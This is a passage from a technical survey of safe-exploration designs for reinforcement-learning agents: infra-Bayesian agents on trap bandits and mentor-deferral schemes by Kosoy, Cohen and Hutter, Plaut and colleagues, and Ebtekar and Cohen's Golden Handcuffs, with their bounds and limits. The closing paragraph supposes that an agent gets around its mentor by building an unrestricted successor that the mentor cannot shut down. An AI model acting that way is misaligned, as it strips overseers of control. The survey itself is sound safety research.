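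Aryal and colleagues implemented such an agent for problems without states. Its belief is a set of evaluators, each of which scores a policy with return f as

λ E_μ[f] + b,

where μ is a probability distribution over histories and λ is a weight. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. When an observation rules out some histories, their contribution moves into b instead of disappearing, which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. If the set contains only one evaluator, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

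In one test, the probability of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other, and could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4. This guarantee holds however the probabilities change, as long as they stay within the assumed ranges. The Bayesian agents in the comparison had priors concentrated on extreme cases, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

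Their trap bandit of May 2026 is a harder test. In a risky world, the arm that usually gives more reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm usually gave more reward and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table were greedy, so they always took the arm with the highest expected immediate reward.

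| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In risky worlds, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. In the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent and the Bayesian agent with the correct prior therefore pulled it once, while the agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than the Bayesian agent with the correct prior, but it didn't need to know how common risky worlds were.

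Aryal and colleagues also tested posterior sampling, but none of their Bayesian agents planned over hyperstates, so the experiment doesn't compare infra-Bayesian agents with Bayes-optimal ones. A Bayes-optimal planner would better account for what it could learn, but with the wrong prior it would still start out 99% sure that the world was safe.

In mostly safe worlds, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose that arm 99 times out of 100. To learn that the better arm was safe, the agent would have had to pull it many more times, and each of those pulls looked too dangerous under its worst-case rule.

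## 2019 to 2026: asking a mentor before acting

The infra-Bayesian agent had no safe way to find out whether the better arm was a trap, but someone who already knew could have shown the agent. Since 2019, several designs have let an agent hand a decision to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that chooses the action for it.

### Why help changes the result

In the mirror-image pair of environments, an unaided agent has no data on which action is fatal, but a mentor can provide it. Suppose the mentor knows which action is harmless and the agent lets it act first. The mentor takes action a in one environment and action b in the other, so the agent learns which environment it is in. It can then act alone from the second step onwards, with zero regret in both environments.

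Kosoy points out that people already know enough to avoid the traps in any task a person can do, but much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down as a prior. An agent can learn it by watching people.

An asymptotically optimal agent provably must try everything, including jumping off the cliff. An agent with a mentor can avoid the jump if it only has to do as well as the mentor.

An agent could match its mentor by deferring at every step, but it would use up the mentor's time and never outperform the mentor. A design therefore needs a rule for when to ask, and preferably a proof that the agent asks less and less often.

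### Delegating any action that might be fatal

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* is for MDPs with finitely many states and no resets. The agent starts with N equally likely candidates, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's habits. Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor and imposes two conditions on it:

- It never takes an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
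- In every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some number ε.

Otherwise the mentor can be mediocre. In a bandit without traps, even a mentor that picks arms at random is good enough.

The agent uses posterior sampling with an added check:

1. It draws a new candidate at the start of each interval.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every remaining candidate. If so, the action can't be fatal, and the agent takes it.
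3. If not, the agent delegates, and observes both the mentor's action and the result.
4. It updates its belief and discards any candidate whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

Suppose the agent faces the same door but can no longer inspect it. The mentor never opens the door if it leads to the trap. If it leads to the good room, the mentor opens it one time in ten and otherwise waits. The prior is even and η is 0.05. When the agent draws the good room, it would open the door, but the mentor would never do so under the other candidate, so the agent delegates. If the mentor opens the door, the agent learns that the room is good. Each time the mentor waits, the good room becomes less likely, and after 28 waits its probability falls below η. The agent then discards that candidate and stays outside forever. If the room is good, the agent makes this mistake with probability 0.9²⁸,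 or about 5%.

Discarding candidates lets the agent act while a small risk remains, and it also limits how often the agent delegates to the mentor. Suppose the agent delegates because it is unsure about the action it wants to take. The mentor then takes this action with probability above ε under candidates with a total probability of at least η, and never takes it under other candidates that also total at least η. The mentor's choice therefore provides, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

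However, the agent may discard the true candidate, and it could then mistake a fatal action for a safe one. The probability of discarding the true candidate is at most η(N − 1). With ten candidates and ε = 0.1, a threshold of η = 0.01 allows a risk of up to 9% and about 2,300 delegations, ignoring a constant factor. A threshold of 0.001 reduces the maximum risk to 0.9% but allows about 23,000 delegations.

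Kosoy balances the two by choosing η to suit the discount factor γ. The total regret is then at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999, the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead, and the two expressions equal 1,000 and 10. Regret is measured against the optimal policy, so a patient enough agent outperforms a mediocre mentor.

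But the omitted factors can be large. The regret bound grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 candidates, so even if the other factors are close to 1, the bound is informative only for an agent that looks about 10¹² steps ahead.

### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

Cohen and colleagues wanted a design that works in any computable environment, so a finite list of candidates was not enough. Their agent, Mentee, which appeared earlier in the grid of traps, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. It asks with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor. In the grid, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps and received more reward than the mentor. However, only its exploration is safe, because on other steps it maximizes expected reward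 and can still destroy itself if it misjudges an unfamiliar action.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the agent's own actions cautious as well. Their agent ranks the candidate environments by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen level β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set.

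To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. Let X be the value that this mentor would achieve in this environment, Y the agent's own worst-case value, and Z a random number between 0 and 2. The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y is 0, meaning that every policy might earn nothing.

Suppose that at the door the trap has a probability of 0.15 and β is 0.9. The good room's probability of 0.85 is below β, so the agent must also consider the trap. If we scale values so that the good room is worth 1, staying outside is worth 0.5 and inspecting is worth 0.45 in the worst case. Without a mentor, the agent would therefore stay outside forever, like the max-min agent. Suppose instead that the agent knows the mentor would inspect the door. With probability 0.85 it draws the good room, where the mentor's policy is worth 0.9, and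 it then defers if Z is below 0.4. It therefore asks with probability 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 at each step, and the mentor inspects the door after about six steps on average.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking tends to zero, though they do not say how quickly. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any event that a program can recognize from the history within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

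1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and c is the prior probability of a "doomed" copy of it, divided by w. The doomed copy behaves exactly like the true environment until E happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the doomed copy from the true environment, so the copy's probability remains c times that of the true environment. If β is high enough, the doomed copy probably stays in the set the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. Leike and Hutter used a similar threat in their dogmatic prior to keep AIXI following a useless policy forever. A mentor removes this danger if it causes E and nothing bad happens, because that rules out the doomed copy.

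The designer doesn't have to think of E, but the guarantee can require extreme caution. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, reducing the probability of failure to 5% requires β to be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment has a higher probability by the time the agent takes over. If w rises to 0.5, a β of 0.999975 is enough.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

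Plaut and colleagues don't use a belief over environments. Their agent never observes rewards and learns only from what the mentor does. They describe each state by n numbers, so the distance between any two states can be measured. They allow infinitely many states because a real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

A standard learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action in the current state. The agent then finds the nearest earlier state that was unfamiliar at the time and in which the mentor chose the predicted action. If the distance to that state exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor what to do and does it. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. The agent also asks occasionally at random to train the predictor.

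The proof needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the agent copies in one state what the mentor did in another, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's own choice by at most L times the distance between the states. In their example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also apply to a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the description of the state has to reflect the jump by placing the two spots further apart.

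Over T steps, the number of wrong predictions grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)). But the agent acts on a wrong prediction only near a state where the mentor took the same action, so each mistake adds a risk of at most L times the threshold. With a threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)), the total added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Even if going wrong loses the reward of all T steps, the expected loss is about T times this risk, so average regret per step tends to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks at the same rate. The next table gives T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constant factors.

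| Numbers describing a state | T = 10⁶ | T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

For a camera image with thousands of numbers, the bound would allow a question at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that recorded examples could replace many of the questions. They also acknowledge that the agent must measure distances perfectly. This amounts to always recognizing an unfamiliar situation, which is an unsolved problem.

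### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen published *Golden Handcuffs* in April 2026. Their agent is AIXI with a wider range of possible rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior includes environments where the reward can fall to −L, for some large L. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new.

If we average rewards per step, the best possible future is worth 1. Suppose the agent gives probability q to a reward of −L forever. The value of its future is then at most

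(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to lower this to −1, the level at which a mentor takes over. The agent starts avoiding risks at probabilities well below that. Staying outside is worth 0.5 on this scale, so the agent would refuse to open the door if the probability of disaster were above 0.05%, even if it were otherwise certain of finding the good room.

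Unless a mentor is already in charge, the agent does the following at step t:

1. It computes the highest value it can expect under its belief. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), it also draws a mentor at random and gives it control for the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If neither rule applies, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The random handovers let the agent learn from strategies that it would be too cautious to try. With γ = 0.99, they put a mentor in control for about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. The expected number of value-based handovers is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), however long the agent runs, where w is again the prior probability of the true environment. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 7 million.

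Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. For any small ε > 0, the expected number of the first T steps on which it falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The result holds for every mentor that the agent has a reasonable chance of drawing.

### Simple unprecedented events

The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs covers events that are simple and unprecedented. An event is simple if a short program can detect it in the record of actions, observations and rewards. For example, if an office agent has never emailed anyone outside the company, its first such email would be a simple unprecedented event, because a short program could detect it in the log.

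The universal prior includes an environment that behaves normally until the first outside email and then gives −L forever. If the program that recognizes the event is K bits long, this environment needs only about K bits more than the true one, so its probability is at least about 2^(−K) times as large. Nothing the agent has seen counts against it, because the event has never happened. The theorem states that if

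L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this holds with certainty, and the required L does not depend on how complicated the true environment is.

One outside email from a mentor doesn't necessarily allow the agent to send more. The program "stop at the fifth outside email" is only slightly longer than "stop at the first", so the fifth email is still fairly novel. If L is 1,000 times the minimum above, the mentors must send the first 36 emails before the theorem allows the agent to send one.

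Each additional bit in the description doubles the required L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of at least 10³⁰, even before counting the constant C. A large L also weakens the performance guarantee, because the bound on the total squared shortfall contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The shortfall at each step is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if this term is smaller than T. For L = 999, that takes more than 10²⁰ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

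### Four designs compared

| Design | What the mentor must be like | When the agent asks | Performance guarantee | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters traps, sometimes acts optimally | The mentor might never take the action the agent wants to take | Close to optimal for a patient agent | About (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times in total |
| Cohen and Hutter | Does not cause the disaster in question | The mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case | At least the mentor's value in the limit | Probability tends to zero |
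| Plaut and colleagues | Its choices carry over to similar states | No similar state with the same advice, or at random | Average regret against the mentor tends to zero | Share of steps about T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Does not cause the disaster in question | Predicted value is −1 or less, or at random | At least the best mentor's value on almost all steps | Share of steps about T^(−1/3) log T |

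The performance guarantees differ in where the comparison starts. Both Kosoy, and Plaut and colleagues, compare the agent with a policy that starts from the same initial state and runs separately. If only the agent enters a trap, its regret includes everything it has lost. The other two designs compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap can still meet the standard, as it can with asymptotic optimality. These two designs' protection against traps therefore comes from the theorems about unprecedented events.

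In return, these two designs work in any computable environment that is among the candidates (realizability). Kosoy's method needs a finite list of candidates that includes the true environment, and the method of Plaut and colleagues needs a reliable measure of similarity.

All four designs are supported by proofs but not by experiments. The closest experiment tested Mentee, which uses a different rule for deciding when to ask and neither form of pessimism when it acts on its own. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the later designs.

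### When the mentor is wrong

A mentor's mistakes can undermine all these guarantees. Kosoy's agent treats anything the mentor might do as safe, so if the mentor occasionally takes a fatal action, the agent will treat that action as harmless. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such mistake in 10,000 requests for help is 63%. Asking less often reduces this risk and saves the mentor's time.

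Ebtekar and Cohen reply that their mentor needs to know only one safe action in each situation, which is easier than recognizing and blocking every dangerous action, as an overseer must. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that a dangerous plan may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry it out, yet the same person might fail to see the danger when an agent begins it.

But the mentor may have to take over in a situation that it would never have got into itself. Cohen and Hutter give an example. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased. This would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. If β is close to 1, the choice that finally convinces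 the observer is probably one of the mentor's fair flips, although the agent's earlier choices provided most of the evidence. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't prevent the observer from becoming convinced. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can remain safe when they inherit the results of other policies' actions.

### Priors that no computer can use

The universal prior behind Golden Handcuffs is not computable. Cohen and Hutter's version restricts the candidates to programs with limited time and memory, but it is still far too slow for a capable agent. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can stand in for the ideal prior, because some recent work attributes the networks' success to a similar preference for simple explanations.

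That may be true of ordinary predictions, but the safety theorem depends on very small probabilities of things that have never happened. With L = 999, the agent must notice when the probability of disaster reaches 0.2%. The models of the robot's corridor all predicted a flat floor where there was a staircase. If a network assigns a new danger a probability of one in a million, the predicted value hardly changes and the agent doesn't call the mentor.

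### The price of avoiding novelty

New things are often harmless or even good, but the Golden Handcuffs agent can't tell in advance which ones are. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to bring about an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, if a short program can recognize that outcome. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these are safe. Adding mentors raises the standard the agent must match but weakens the protection, because an event is no longer unprecedented once any mentor has caused it.

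A harmful event can also be too complicated for the guarantee to cover. If no short program can recognize it, the required L may be impractically large.

Cohen and Hutter still expect a cautious agent to outperform people. They argue that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit these. However, the calculation with w = 0.01 and c = 0.001 required a β of 0.9999995, and far fewer patterns are that certain. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to show whether any value of L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance on real tasks.

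They also don't solve the problem that the agent might get around the mentor by building a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and shut it down, but might be unable to stop the successor.
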